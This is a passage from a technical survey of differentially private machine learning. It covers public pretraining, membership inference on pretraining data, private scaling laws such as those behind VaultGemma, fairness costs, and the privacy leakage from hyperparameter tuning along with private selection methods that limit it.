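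The count of seven may be too high. One technique on that list, fine-tuning a small selection of a network's parameters, beat fine-tuning the whole network on the three datasets in its original paper. But on Caltech 256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, selecting 1% of the parameters gave 42.6% accuracy, while training only the last layer gave 80.7%. Most comparisons also used three runs, which is enough to confirm a large gain but not to rule out a small one. Combining techniques often added nothing, and the benefit of augmentation almost vanished at ε = 0.1. Many of the original records also left out the privacy loss from the tuning runs used to reach them.

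### What public pretraining adds

Pretraining on public data has raised accuracy far more than any of these changes to DP-SGD. The developer trains a network on data outside the privacy guarantee, then fine-tunes it on the private records with DP-SGD. In the experiments with 500 seeds, Bao and Bindschaedler obtained these average accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Training | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
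|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 42.5% | 66.6% | 77.6% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.3% |

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. The pretrained network was also larger and more modern, so the difference between the rows is not due to pretraining alone. But at ε = 8, privacy lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first row and only 0.3 in the second. Results for ImageNet itself are similar. The best private training from scratch in their survey reached 39.2% at ε = 8, while a network pretrained on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection, reached 81.7% at ε = 4.

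A pretrained network already has useful filters, so private training only has to adapt them. The developer can also freeze most of the parameters, which reduces the total noise added. Freezing helps most when each class has few examples. On Caltech 256, privately fine-tuning the whole network gave 30.6% accuracy, while fine-tuning only the last layer gave 80.7%. On CIFAR-10, which has thousands of images per class, fine-tuning more of the network worked better.

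Language models went through the same change in 2021. Li and colleagues, who introduced ghost clipping, found that private fine-tuning of large pretrained models could outperform strong non-private baselines. Da Yu and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their private RoBERTa-Large scored 87.8% at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy.

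In both projects, larger pretrained models did better, even though the length of the noise grows with the number of trained parameters. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 to turn structured data into text. Scores on a standard measure of overlap with human-written text rose from 38.5 for the smallest model to 43.8 for the largest, compared with a best score of 48.1 without privacy. The length of the noise is therefore a poor guide to how well fine-tuning works, because a better starting point can outweigh the extra noise. However, the ε values reported by Li and colleagues are too low because their code shuffled the data.

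### Is public data really public?

In a 2022 position paper, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini objected to describing models as private when they are pretrained on public web data and then fine-tuned with differential privacy. One of their arguments is that web data include private information. People post about others without consent, and something shared with a few readers can end up in a training set. Calling the fine-tuned model "private" may mislead the people whose data were used in pretraining, because the guarantee does not cover them.

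They also argued that the usual benchmarks make the method look better than it is. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both contain photographs of animals and vehicles, so a high score after pretraining on ImageNet and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the method works on medical scans or other sensitive data that look nothing like the public web. For language models, the benchmark texts may already be in the pretraining data.

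Membership inference supports the first objection. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, by Abascal, Wu and colleagues, describes an attack that tries to identify a model's pretraining data using only the fine-tuned version. Most attacks look at the model's confidence in a record's correct label. The attacker can't do this if pretraining taught the model to recognise one set of objects and fine-tuning replaced those labels with breeds of cats and dogs.

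Their attack instead extends the imitation models of Shokri and colleagues to both pretraining and fine-tuning. The attacker pretrains many models, some with the target record and some without it, fine-tunes them all, and compares the probabilities they assign to every class for that record. The attack detected pretraining records through image classifiers and language models, including classifiers fine-tuned privately. It requires a strong attacker who can sample data like those used in both stages and who knows the network design and training method.

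Abascal and colleagues also point out a gap in the guarantee for fine-tuning records. Suppose a company fine-tunes with ε = 0.5, and Alice's record is in both its data and the web data used for pretraining. The guarantee compares fine-tuning with and without her record, starting from the same pretrained model. If that model has already memorised the record, removing it from the fine-tuning data makes little difference, and an attacker may still find it.

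Defenders of public pretraining can reply that the privacy guarantee is meant to cover only the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model is already available to everyone, a hospital that fine-tunes it privately exposes nothing new about the web data, and its patients stay protected as long as their records were not also in that data. Refusing to use the model would make the hospital's classifier worse without protecting anyone whose data is on the web. This argument is sound for models that are already public, but weaker for a company that pretrains on an internal collection and sells access only to fine-tuned versions, since those versions may be the only way the collection's records can leak.

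Pretraining doesn't always need personal data. Bao and Bindschaedler confirmed this by pretraining a network on images generated by random mathematical processes. It reached 72.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, and pretraining on satellite photographs gave 70.8%. Both are far above the roughly 57% from training entirely on the private images, but far below the 98% possible with ImageNet, whose photographs are closely related to the private ones. So pretraining still provides part of its benefit when the public data look nothing like the private data.

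In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested what a language model can learn from private fine-tuning on data it has not seen. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose public pretraining data end in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science created after that cutoff. They then gave the model each title, had it write an article, and used another language model to split the result into single claims and check them against the real article.

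| Fine-tuning | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved both scores by four to five points. Private fine-tuning achieved less than half that gain on science and almost none on AI, where the subjects were often newer than the pretraining data. The AI scores are uncertain by about four points either way, so the small drop at ε = 8 could be chance. Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. The critics would expect this result, since much of what a privately fine-tuned model appears to know comes from its public pretraining. The test concerns factual knowledge, though, and private fine-tuning can still teach a model a task or a style, as the MNLI results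 show.

Developers can easily miss this weakness because they often judge private language models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. On the science articles, the private model at ε = 16 often had the better perplexity while making fewer correct claims.

### Private pretraining and its scaling laws

Training the whole model privately removes the dispute over public data, but then all the parameters have to be trained with noisy gradients. To find the best way to use a fixed amount of computation for such training, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of the language model BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They used 18 noise levels and recorded the loss throughout each run. They then used these measurements to estimate the loss for other combinations of model size, batch size, number of steps and ε.

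The computation for a training run is roughly six times the product of the parameter count, batch size, sequence length in tokens and number of steps. For a fixed amount of computation, a larger model leaves less for large batches, which matter more in private training. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while under ordinary scaling laws the best size is about 10 billion. Ordinary training works best with about 20 tokens per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000 for private training with ε between 1 and 10.

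More computation also eventually stops helping. With 100 million records and ε = 1, the loss hardly improves beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the model has 114 million parameters. By then, larger batches barely reduce the noise, so only more data or a weaker privacy guarantee would help. To train a billion-parameter model optimally, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and roughly 10²³ operations.

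These estimates assume that batch size affects training only through the noise. All the runs used batches of 1,024, and the researchers calculated the effect of larger ones afterwards. They note that this may understate the benefit of large batches. The estimates are also for BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, whereas most current language models predict the next one.

Google used a refined version of these laws to plan VaultGemma. According to the *VaultGemma* report, the predicted loss was within 1% of the actual loss. The team shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens so that it could use larger batches. Each batch had about half a million sequences, so the noise in the averaged gradient had a length of only about 0.04C, despite the model's billion parameters.

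VaultGemma has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ under zero-out adjacency. The unit of privacy is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, after the program has sampled the documents and packed them into sequences. A sequence can contain several short documents, and a long document can span many sequences. The program sampled some documents up to seven times and treated each copy as a separate unit. By the standard conversion, a short document sampled seven times has ε = 14 and δ ≈ 0.0009, and a person who wrote many documents has even less protection.

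The team tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from a training text and comparing its continuation with the next 50. In about a million attempts, it never reproduced the text, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced training text at a detectable rate. This result is consistent with the privacy guarantee, but the test is much easier to pass than membership inference.

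The next table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

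The VaultGemma team concludes that privately trained models now match non-private models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma falls slightly short of that on HellaSwag. It trails Gemma 3 most on general knowledge, which depends on facts that may appear in only a few documents.

Ramesh and colleagues found the same weakness when they had the models write Wikipedia articles. On science subjects, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. The science articles date from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have, yet the two scored about the same. On AI subjects, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, ahead of GPT-2's 27.7% but behind Gemma 3's 51.9%.

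Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model that reproduced a fact from a single record would reveal that record. But a private model can also get such facts wrong instead of leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong ones more likely. In a separate test, they trained the smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. At ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 epochs. That threshold depends on the batch size and the amount of other data, so it does not directly apply to a model like VaultGemma.

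### A limit under the worst-case attacker

Murat Bilgehan Ertan and Marten van Dijk proved a limit on how little noise DP-SGD can use in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*. They consider one epoch of M shuffled batches. If

σ < 1/√(2 ln M),

then some attacker has a false positive rate and a false negative rate that add up to no more than about

½ · (1 + 1/√(4π ln M)).

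Blind guessing gives error rates that sum to 1. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390, the threshold for σ is 0.29, and the error rates sum to at most 0.56.

The proof uses the same kind of attack as Chua and colleagues' lower bound for shuffling, which checks whether the largest batch value exceeds a threshold. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the largest of M batch values without the target record rarely exceeds √(2 ln M), while the value of the batch with the record is centred on 1/σ. Once 1/σ exceeds √(2 ln M), the attacker only has to check whether the largest value is above 1/σ. With 390 batches and σ = 1/√(2 ln M), this detects the record about 55% of the time, with about 10% false positives.

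The theorem assumes the attacker sees every noisy update, knows the sum of all the other clipped gradients, and targets a record whose gradient reaches the clipping norm. These are the usual assumptions behind a differential privacy guarantee, and the limit may not apply to a weaker attacker. A similar result holds for Poisson sampling, but the attacker's advantage over guessing is about 37% smaller because the record has a 37% chance of never entering a batch.

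The noise threshold falls very slowly as the number of batches M grows, from 0.29 for 390 batches to 0.17 for 23 million. Meeting it is far from sufficient for privacy. For CIFAR-10 with noise exactly at the threshold, a lower bound for shuffling shows that ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25.

Ertan and van Dijk also trained networks with noise at the threshold. With batches of 128, even this much noise cut a standard image network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 epochs. They conclude that the noise limits accuracy however long the network trains. The theorem does not depend on this experiment, which is weak evidence for such a limit because they tuned only the clipping norm for private training and chose the learning rate and other settings without noise. With batches of 512, the same network reached 61.9%, and De and colleagues had already reported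 81.4% at ε = 8, a far stronger privacy guarantee. VaultGemma's σ of 0.61 is also well above the threshold, which is about 0.2 for a run of its length. The theorem therefore rules out strong worst-case privacy at very low σ, but it does not rule out useful models trained with more noise and large batches.

### Who loses the accuracy

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that DP-SGD reduces accuracy most for groups with few training examples, which often already had lower accuracy. They found this in tasks such as classifying faces by age and gender and judging the sentiment of tweets.

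Their explanation starts with clipping. A model makes larger errors on an underrepresented group, so that group's gradients are longer and clipping shortens them more. Suppose a batch has 90 majority examples with gradients of length 1 and 10 minority examples with gradients of length 5. Before clipping, the minority supplies 50 of the 140 units of gradient length, or 36%. After clipping with C = 1, it supplies 10 of 100, or 10%. The program also adds as much noise to the minority's weaker signal as to the majority's.

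Later work suggested that group size matters less than the gradients themselves. Depeng Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that even an overrepresented group can lose more accuracy if its examples are harder and so have longer gradients. Maria Esipova and colleagues argued in 2022 that unequal accuracy loss arises mainly because clipping shortens some gradients more than others, which changes the update's direction. Both explanations fit Rehn and colleagues' finding that a small C reduces accuracy most on the hardest classes.

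PATE, a different private training method, can reduce the gap. It splits the private data among many "teacher" models, which vote on labels for public examples. Noise is added only to the votes, and a "student" model then learns from the noisy results. In *DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021), when a set of handwritten digits had only a tenth of the usual eights, the student recognised eights about twice as often as a DP-SGD model with the same ε. On photographs of house numbers with half the usual eights, both methods recognised fewer than 5% of them. PATE also needs public examples similar to the private ones, which a hospital, for instance, may not have.

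In 2023, Anderson Santana de Oliveira and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, which was to tune the settings for private training. Earlier studies had mostly reused settings that worked well without privacy. With the tuned settings, DP-SGD did not necessarily make performance less equal across groups. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which shows how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, whereas most earlier studies had used accuracy.

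Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this claim on six datasets, including income records, bar exam results and photographs of faces. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, activation function, optimiser and clipping norm, mostly at ε = 5, and measured the gap between two groups in several ways. Tuning for private training often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than reusing non-private settings, but it did not reliably remove the extra gap caused by private training. The results also depended on the measure used. On the income data, DP-SGD widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC, which may explain part of the disagreement with the 2023 study.

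Demelius and colleagues also tested a variant of DP-SGD from Esipova and colleagues that scales all the gradients together to preserve the direction of the update. Its effect on fairness also depended on the other settings, so a developer cannot rely on it without tuning them. Every training run on the private records during tuning adds to the privacy loss, and for the smaller datasets the search covered 384 combinations of settings for each private method.

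## How hyperparameter tuning leaks private information

The accounting described so far covers one training run. Developers rarely know the best learning rate, clipping norm, batch size or number of steps beforehand, so they train the model many times with different values of these hyperparameters and keep the version that scores best on validation data. The ε they publish often covers only the winning run, as Ding and Wu observed in *Revisiting Hyperparameter Tuning with Differential Privacy* (2022). According to *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025), work with state-of-the-art accuracy usually ignores the privacy loss from tuning. Its examples include the language models of Li and colleagues and the image classifiers of De and colleagues.

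These searches can be extensive. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026), which proposes a new private optimiser, lists the best learning rate and number of steps for each of three image datasets at five values of ε. It found all 15 pairs by grid search, which tries every combination of the candidate values.

*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) separates the privacy loss of the hyperparameter search from that of the final run and combines the two by composition. If a developer tries several learning rates on the same private records, the privacy loss of the search has to cover both the trial runs and the choice between them. Reporting only the final run's ε treats the search's privacy loss as zero, which is correct only if the private records did not influence the settings, as with defaults fixed in advance or settings taken from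 public data.

Some recent work accounts for the privacy loss from tuning. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reserves half of its total μ for choosing the learning rate of its private baselines. Values of μ combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if the total is 1 and tuning uses 0.5, √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 remains for the final run. This private selection covered only the learning rate. The clipping norm, sampling rate and number of epochs came from the pooled results of a separate search, and the guarantee would not cover any influence that private records had on such a search.

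### Tuning without privacy

Some developers tune with ordinary training, which is faster and less noisy, then train once with DP-SGD using the best settings. The noise-free search for a clipping norm that Ponomareva and colleagues suggest is an example if it uses the private records. The final run is private for any fixed settings, but these settings were chosen using the raw data, without noise to hide any one record's effect on them.

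Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show how this can expose training records. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that in this case separates two classes of points in the plane with a straight line. For a point x with label y, which is 1 or −1, the training objective is

‖w‖² + α · max(0, 1 − y(w · x + b)),

where w and b define the line. The hyperparameter α sets the penalty for points that are on the wrong side of the line or too close to it. At a small α, training mostly keeps w small and tolerates such points. At a large α, they pull the line towards themselves.

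The training set had 40 points in two clusters, with centres about six standard deviations apart. Raising α lowered the classifier's accuracy. Papernot and Steinke then added eight outliers, labelled as one class but less than two standard deviations from the centre of the other. Accuracy now peaked at an α of around 8. Anyone who saw a published setting of 8 could infer that the outliers were in the data, however much noise the final training run used.

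The example adds eight records, whereas differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one. But if the search is deterministic and the outliers are added one at a time, at least one addition must change the published setting. The datasets before and after that addition are neighbours, yet a certain α appears with probability 1 for one and 0 for the other, so no finite ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1. Ordinary training has some randomness, such as the order of the examples, which may obscure the change, but nobody has calibrated it to hide a record.

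Papernot and Steinke constructed the data to make the effect visible, and the outliers are a sixth of the enlarged dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 records, one record will rarely change which of a dozen learning rates performs best. The chosen settings also carry little information, at most four bits for a choice among 16 candidates, but one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular person was in the data.

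Keeping the settings secret is not a reliable defence. Earlier membership inference attacks based on imitation models were mostly designed for attackers who knew the target's hyperparameters. Pradhan and colleagues developed an attack that doesn't require this knowledge. The attacker tries several candidate settings and keeps the one whose imitation models have a loss distribution closest to the target's. Against non-private image classifiers, this attack worked about as well as one that used the true settings, and the learning rate it found was similar to the real one. It was somewhat less effective against private models with ε = 8.

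Non-private tuning can also reduce accuracy, because the best settings for ordinary training may not suit DP-SGD. Papernot and Steinke cite earlier work in which the two methods differed even in their best activation function, which determines how each unit in the network responds to its input.

### Releasing the best of several private runs

If the trial runs also use DP-SGD, each one is private by itself, but the developer still has to work out how much they reveal together. Composition gives an upper limit on this, which holds even if every trial model is published. Suppose there are 16 trials like the 10,000-step run in the earlier example, each with μ = 0.25. Together they have μ = 0.25 × √16 = 1, which raises ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ from about 0.94 for one trial to 4.36 for all 16.

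It seems that releasing only one of the 16 models should cost much less than releasing them all. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar showed in 2019 that this is not true in general, and Papernot and Steinke give a simple proof. Their base algorithm, which stands for one private training run, returns either a good result or a bad one. With ε = 1, it has these probabilities on two neighbouring datasets:

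| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset D | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Dataset D′ | 73.1% | 26.9% |

The two probabilities in each column differ by a factor of e, so one run satisfies ε = 1 exactly. If the developer runs the algorithm ten times and releases the best result, that result is bad only if all ten were bad, which happens with probability 0.731¹⁰ ≈ 4.4% on D and 0.269¹⁰ ≈ 0.0002% on D′. The ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the released result has ε = 10. In the same way, the best of m runs, each with privacy parameter ε, can have a privacy parameter as large as mε.

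The privacy loss is this high because releasing the best result also reveals that none of the discarded results was better. If the best result is bad, an attacker learns that every run did badly.

This example matters less as the number of runs grows, because a string of bad results becomes very unlikely. After 37 runs, its probability on D is below 10⁻⁵, so it falls within the failure probability allowed by δ = 10⁻⁵. Papernot and Steinke therefore give another example in which the revealing outcome stays likely. In one version with 100 runs, the base algorithm returns a bad result 99.0% of the time on D and 89.6% of the time on D′. A single run has ε ≈ 2.35, mainly because good results are about ten times as likely on D′. The best of 100 is bad with probability 37% on D and 0.0017% on D′, which again gives ε = 10. The increase in ε is about fourfold instead of a hundredfold, but the revealing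 outcome is now too likely for δ to cover.

Both examples depend on the number of runs being fixed. Papernot and Steinke call the negative result brittle because drawing that number at random from a suitable distribution avoids it.

Selection can also magnify a record's trace when the output is a whole network, as in DP-SGD, rather than a good or bad result. Suppose the trace in a finished model is a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 1 if the record was used and 0 if it was not. An attacker who sees one model can detect the record 9% of the time with 1% false positives. Suppose also that the validation score ranks models by this number, and that the developer trains exactly 100 models and releases the best one. The largest of 100 draws has a standard deviation of only about 0.43, but the record still shifts it by 1, so the attacker now detects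 the record 28% of the time at the same false positive rate.

In ordinary tuning, the validation score depends on thousands of records, and any single record barely affects it. How much hyperparameter selection leaks in practice therefore depends on how strongly one record affects the score, which has to be measured experimentally.

### Auditing the whole search

*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the complete search instead of a single run. Each search trained a series of image classifiers on 5,000 examples, with randomly chosen clipping norms, learning rates and numbers of steps. All the runs had the same ε, and the search released the one with the best score. The attacker saw every step of the released run and had to guess whether a canary had been in the training data.

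For the results below, the canary's gradient had the full clipping length and pointed along a single parameter, which makes it easier to detect than a real image. The attacker measured how strongly the noisy gradients pointed in the same direction. Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment 2,000 times per setting and considered three levels of power:

- With normal training and normal validation, the attacker only inserts the canary. The program picks the model with the lowest loss on ordinary validation data.
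- With normal training and controlled validation, the attacker also chooses the scoring rule, so that the search prefers the model with the clearest trace of the canary.
- With empty training and controlled validation, the dataset contains nothing except the canary, if it is present, so no other gradients obscure it.

The ranges in the table cover two ways of calculating the attacker's score and, for attacks that used an image dataset, three such datasets. The last column gives the upper limit on ε from Papernot and Steinke's general theorem for this kind of search.

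| ε of each run | Normal training and validation | Controlled validation | Empty training, controlled validation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54–0.88 | 0.52–1.11 | 1.17–1.19 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.99–1.41 | 0.91–1.19 | 2.09–2.36 | 3.59 |
| 4 | 1.91–2.13 | 1.74–1.99 | 4.28–4.68 | 6.79 |

Under normal conditions, the attacker extracted less from the whole search than the guarantee for a single run allows. With an empty training set, the measured ε exceeded that of a single run at all three levels but stayed well below the upper limit.

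Letting the attacker control only the validation score did not clearly increase the measured leakage, which was lower than with normal validation at ε = 2 and ε = 4. The true leakage cannot be lower, because the attacker can always choose not to use this extra power. The drop therefore shows how much these measurements depend on the particular attack.

The margin above a single run's ε is small in the real networks, and Xiang and colleagues note that auditors often try several guessing strategies on the same observations and keep the best. They obtained stronger evidence by simulating a simplified version of the search ten million times. An attacker who knows all the other gradients can subtract them, which reduces each training run to one normally distributed number whose mean is higher if the canary was present. The search keeps the largest number, and the attacker compares it with a threshold.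 With an average of 1,000 runs per search and a sampling rate of 0.1, base runs at ε = 1, 2 and 4 gave measured ε values of 1.49, 2.87 and 5.02. Selection therefore leaks more than a single run in the worst case, though the measured values were below both the general upper limit and a tighter one that Xiang and colleagues proved for DP-SGD.

Both experiments used a random number of runs, as the general theorem requires, so neither tested the usual practice of fixing the number. In the experiments with real networks, the average was about 21 runs, but under the distribution that Xiang and colleagues chose, about a fifth of searches stop after one. Those searches leak exactly as much as a single run because they have nothing to select from. Every run was also private, so the results do not apply to tuning without noise, like that in the outlier example.

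Pradhan and colleagues tested a weaker and more realistic attacker, who sees only the final model's outputs and does not know the hyperparameters. They fine-tuned image classifiers, pretrained on public photographs, on 50 or 100 examples per class from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each model, they compared choosing the hyperparameters using the training data with choosing them using separate data from the same source. The second method reveals nothing about the training records.

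The comparison covered models trained at ε = 1, at ε = 8 and without privacy, and measured the true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Tuning on the training data did not significantly increase the true positive rate after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, three comparisons were significant, all for models trained without privacy.

Pradhan and colleagues conclude that current upper limits for private tuning are probably loose, but warn that failing to find extra leakage does not show there is none. Their attacks also fell far short of the theoretical limit at ε = 8, and an attack that detects few records may miss a small increase due to tuning. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect little extra leakage in this kind of fine-tuning, but provides little evidence about attackers who can insert their own records or see the training steps.

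### What the low measurements justify

Xiang and colleagues see their most realistic audit as support for the common practice of ignoring the privacy loss from tuning, though they call that practice non-rigorous. They argue that their strongest audit shows why this loss needs formal accounting. A developer could reasonably tell users that tuning probably added little to what an outsider can learn. Claiming that the finished model satisfies the ε of one run is stronger, because differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and against every attacker.

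Low measured leakage does not justify counting the privacy loss of 20 further tuning runs as zero, just as it does not justify lowering ε for a single run. One audit described earlier measured an ε of only 0.31 for training with a proven ε of 4, but 0.31 cannot serve as the guarantee because a stronger attack might reveal more leakage.

Papernot and Steinke acknowledge that ε can double or even triple once tuning is included, which may exceed a project's privacy budget. In that case, they suggest stating two guarantees, one for the base run and one for the whole system. This is better than reporting the base run alone, because readers can see what each number covers. It also makes published results easier to compare, since a method tuned over hundreds of runs may otherwise appear as private as one that used default settings.

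### Equal ε, different memorisation

Tuning also affects privacy in a way that no privacy accountant measures. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that models with the same ε and δ can memorise very different amounts of private text, depending on their hyperparameters.

They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on about 33,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and two sizes of Llama 2 on profiles of invented authors. For each combination of settings, they calculated the noise needed to reach the same privacy guarantee, with ε between 1 and 16. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the pretrained one, to exclude models that memorised little because they had learned little. Like much of the work they build on, they did not count the privacy loss from their own hyperparameter search.

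For the emails, the secrets were details such as phone numbers. One measure of memorisation was a secret's length divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A high ratio suggests that the model has stored the secret. For the author profiles, Hu and colleagues asked the model which genre each author wrote in and counted the correct answers.

At ε = 8, some versions of the smaller Llama 2 model named the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others got few right. The spread between versions grew with model size, dataset size and ε. Changing the settings affected the results much more than rerunning the same settings with different random choices.

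These results do not contradict differential privacy, because ε is an upper limit on leakage and a model can leak much less. The high scores at ε = 8 are also possible because the guarantee protects only one training example at a time. The dataset in this comparison was four times its original size because it included added paraphrases of the same profiles. A fact that appears in four examples has a group guarantee of ε = 32, which allows almost complete disclosure.

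Using regression, Hu and colleagues estimated that larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates all increased memorisation. On the emails, doubling the learning rate had about four times the effect of doubling the batch size, and doubling the number of steps had nearly three times. Developers often make the same three changes to improve accuracy at a fixed ε, so part of the accuracy gained by tuning can come with more memorisation.

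However, memorisation and overall performance had a correlation of only −0.05 in the audited models, so a developer may be able to find a model that performs well and memorises little. For the same learning rate and total number of examples processed, larger batches with fewer steps led to less memorisation. This is another reason to use large batches, which private training already needs for accuracy.

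Hu and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences. The final models may have different true values of ε below the common limit, because the accountant assumes that the attacker sees every step. Alternatively, the runs may share one pair of ε and δ but have different trade-off functions. To test the first explanation, they audited the final models by comparing losses on canaries in the training data with losses on canaries left out of it. The measured ε varied between models but had a rank correlation of only −0.13 with memorisation. Either the audit was too weak to find the true ε, or the true ε does not determine how many of these secrets a model can reproduce.

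A memorisation test on one model is therefore weak evidence about another trained with different settings, even if the second has a smaller ε. Suppose a regulator tests a model at ε = 4, finds that it reveals no secrets, and approves any model with an ε of 4 or less. A developer could train with a higher learning rate and more steps, still meet that rule, and release a model that reproduces phone numbers.

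As a partial remedy, Hu and colleagues propose choosing among models of acceptable quality by their training settings. Their procedure favours lower learning rates when the product of batch size, steps and learning rate is equal, and larger batches when the computation and learning rate are equal. It then discards any model if another has at least one of these three settings lower and none higher. If several models remain, it selects the one that performs worst. The selected models memorised less than those chosen for the best performance, across different models, datasets and values of ε. Comparing settings does not require access to the private records, whereas measuring how well each candidate reproduces real secrets would use those records again and increase the privacy loss.

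## Tuning hyperparameters with a privacy guarantee

Publishing the best of a fixed number of private runs can leak many times as much information about the training data as one run. In *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, Liu and Talwar (2018) designed a search that avoids this by making the number of runs random.

1. Without using the private data, list the candidate settings and choose a stopping probability γ.
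2. Pick one setting from the list at random and train a model with it, using a private method such as DP-SGD.
3. Score the model, for instance by its accuracy on validation data (which need their own protection if they are private).
4. With probability γ, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.
5. Release the model with the highest score, together with its settings, and keep everything else secret.

The number of runs then has a geometric distribution with an average of 1/γ. At γ = 0.1, the average is ten, but a tenth of searches stop after a single run. A search may try some settings twice and others not at all.

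If every run is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the whole search is 3ε-differentially private. This holds for any γ, so a search that makes 1,000 runs on average has the same guarantee as one that makes ten on average.

### Why a random number of runs helps

In the earlier example with good and bad results, releasing the best of exactly ten runs raised ε from 1 to 10. If the number of runs is instead drawn from a geometric distribution with mean ten, the search releases a bad result with probability 21.4% on one dataset and 3.5% on its neighbour. The ratio of these probabilities is about 6, so ε is only 1.8.

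A bad result is now much weaker evidence about which dataset was used, because the search may have stopped after one run, and this is equally likely on both datasets. Stopping this early also raises the chance of releasing a bad result.

Liu and Talwar prove the general limit by calculating the probability of releasing a particular model x. Let p be the probability that a single run produces x, p₀ the probability that it produces something better, and p₁ = p₀ + p. After m runs, x is the best result if no run produced anything better and at least one produced x, which has probability (1 − p₀)^m − (1 − p₁)^m. Averaging over the geometric distribution gives

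Pr[release x] = γp / [(γ + (1 − γ)p₀) · (γ + (1 − γ)p₁)].

Changing one record alters each of p, p₀ and p₁ by a factor of at most e^ε. The numerator and the two factors in the denominator therefore each change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the whole expression changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε).

A developer who knows what score is good enough can do better by stopping at the first model that reaches it. The probability of releasing a given model x is then the probability that one run produces x, divided by the probability that one run reaches the target. Only these two probabilities can change when the training data changes, so the privacy loss is 2ε. If at least one of the K candidate settings reaches the target half the time, the search takes at most 2K runs on average. If the target is out of reach, the search may never end, so the practical version also stops at random or after a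 maximum number of runs, which slightly increases the privacy loss.

The proof assumes that the attacker sees only the released result. If the attacker also learns the number of runs, perhaps from a computing bill, the analysis for a fixed number of runs applies instead. Repeating the search on the same data after a disappointing result adds further privacy loss.

### Reducing the cost to 2ε

Papernot and Steinke showed that a different distribution for the number of runs lowers the cost without a known target. In the logarithmic distribution, the probability of m runs is

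(1 − γ)^m / (m · ln(1/γ)).

If each possible model has a small probability, the chance of releasing x is now roughly proportional to p / (γ + (1 − γ)p₀). The denominator has one factor instead of two, so the privacy loss falls to 2ε.

Both distributions belong to a family with a shape parameter η (1 for the geometric, 0 for the logarithmic), and the whole search has a privacy parameter of (2 + η)ε. Values of η between −1 and 0 bring this below 2ε, but at the same γ they also mean fewer runs, so the search is less likely to find a good model. Liu and Talwar had already proved that a useful general method cannot avoid roughly doubling ε in the worst case.

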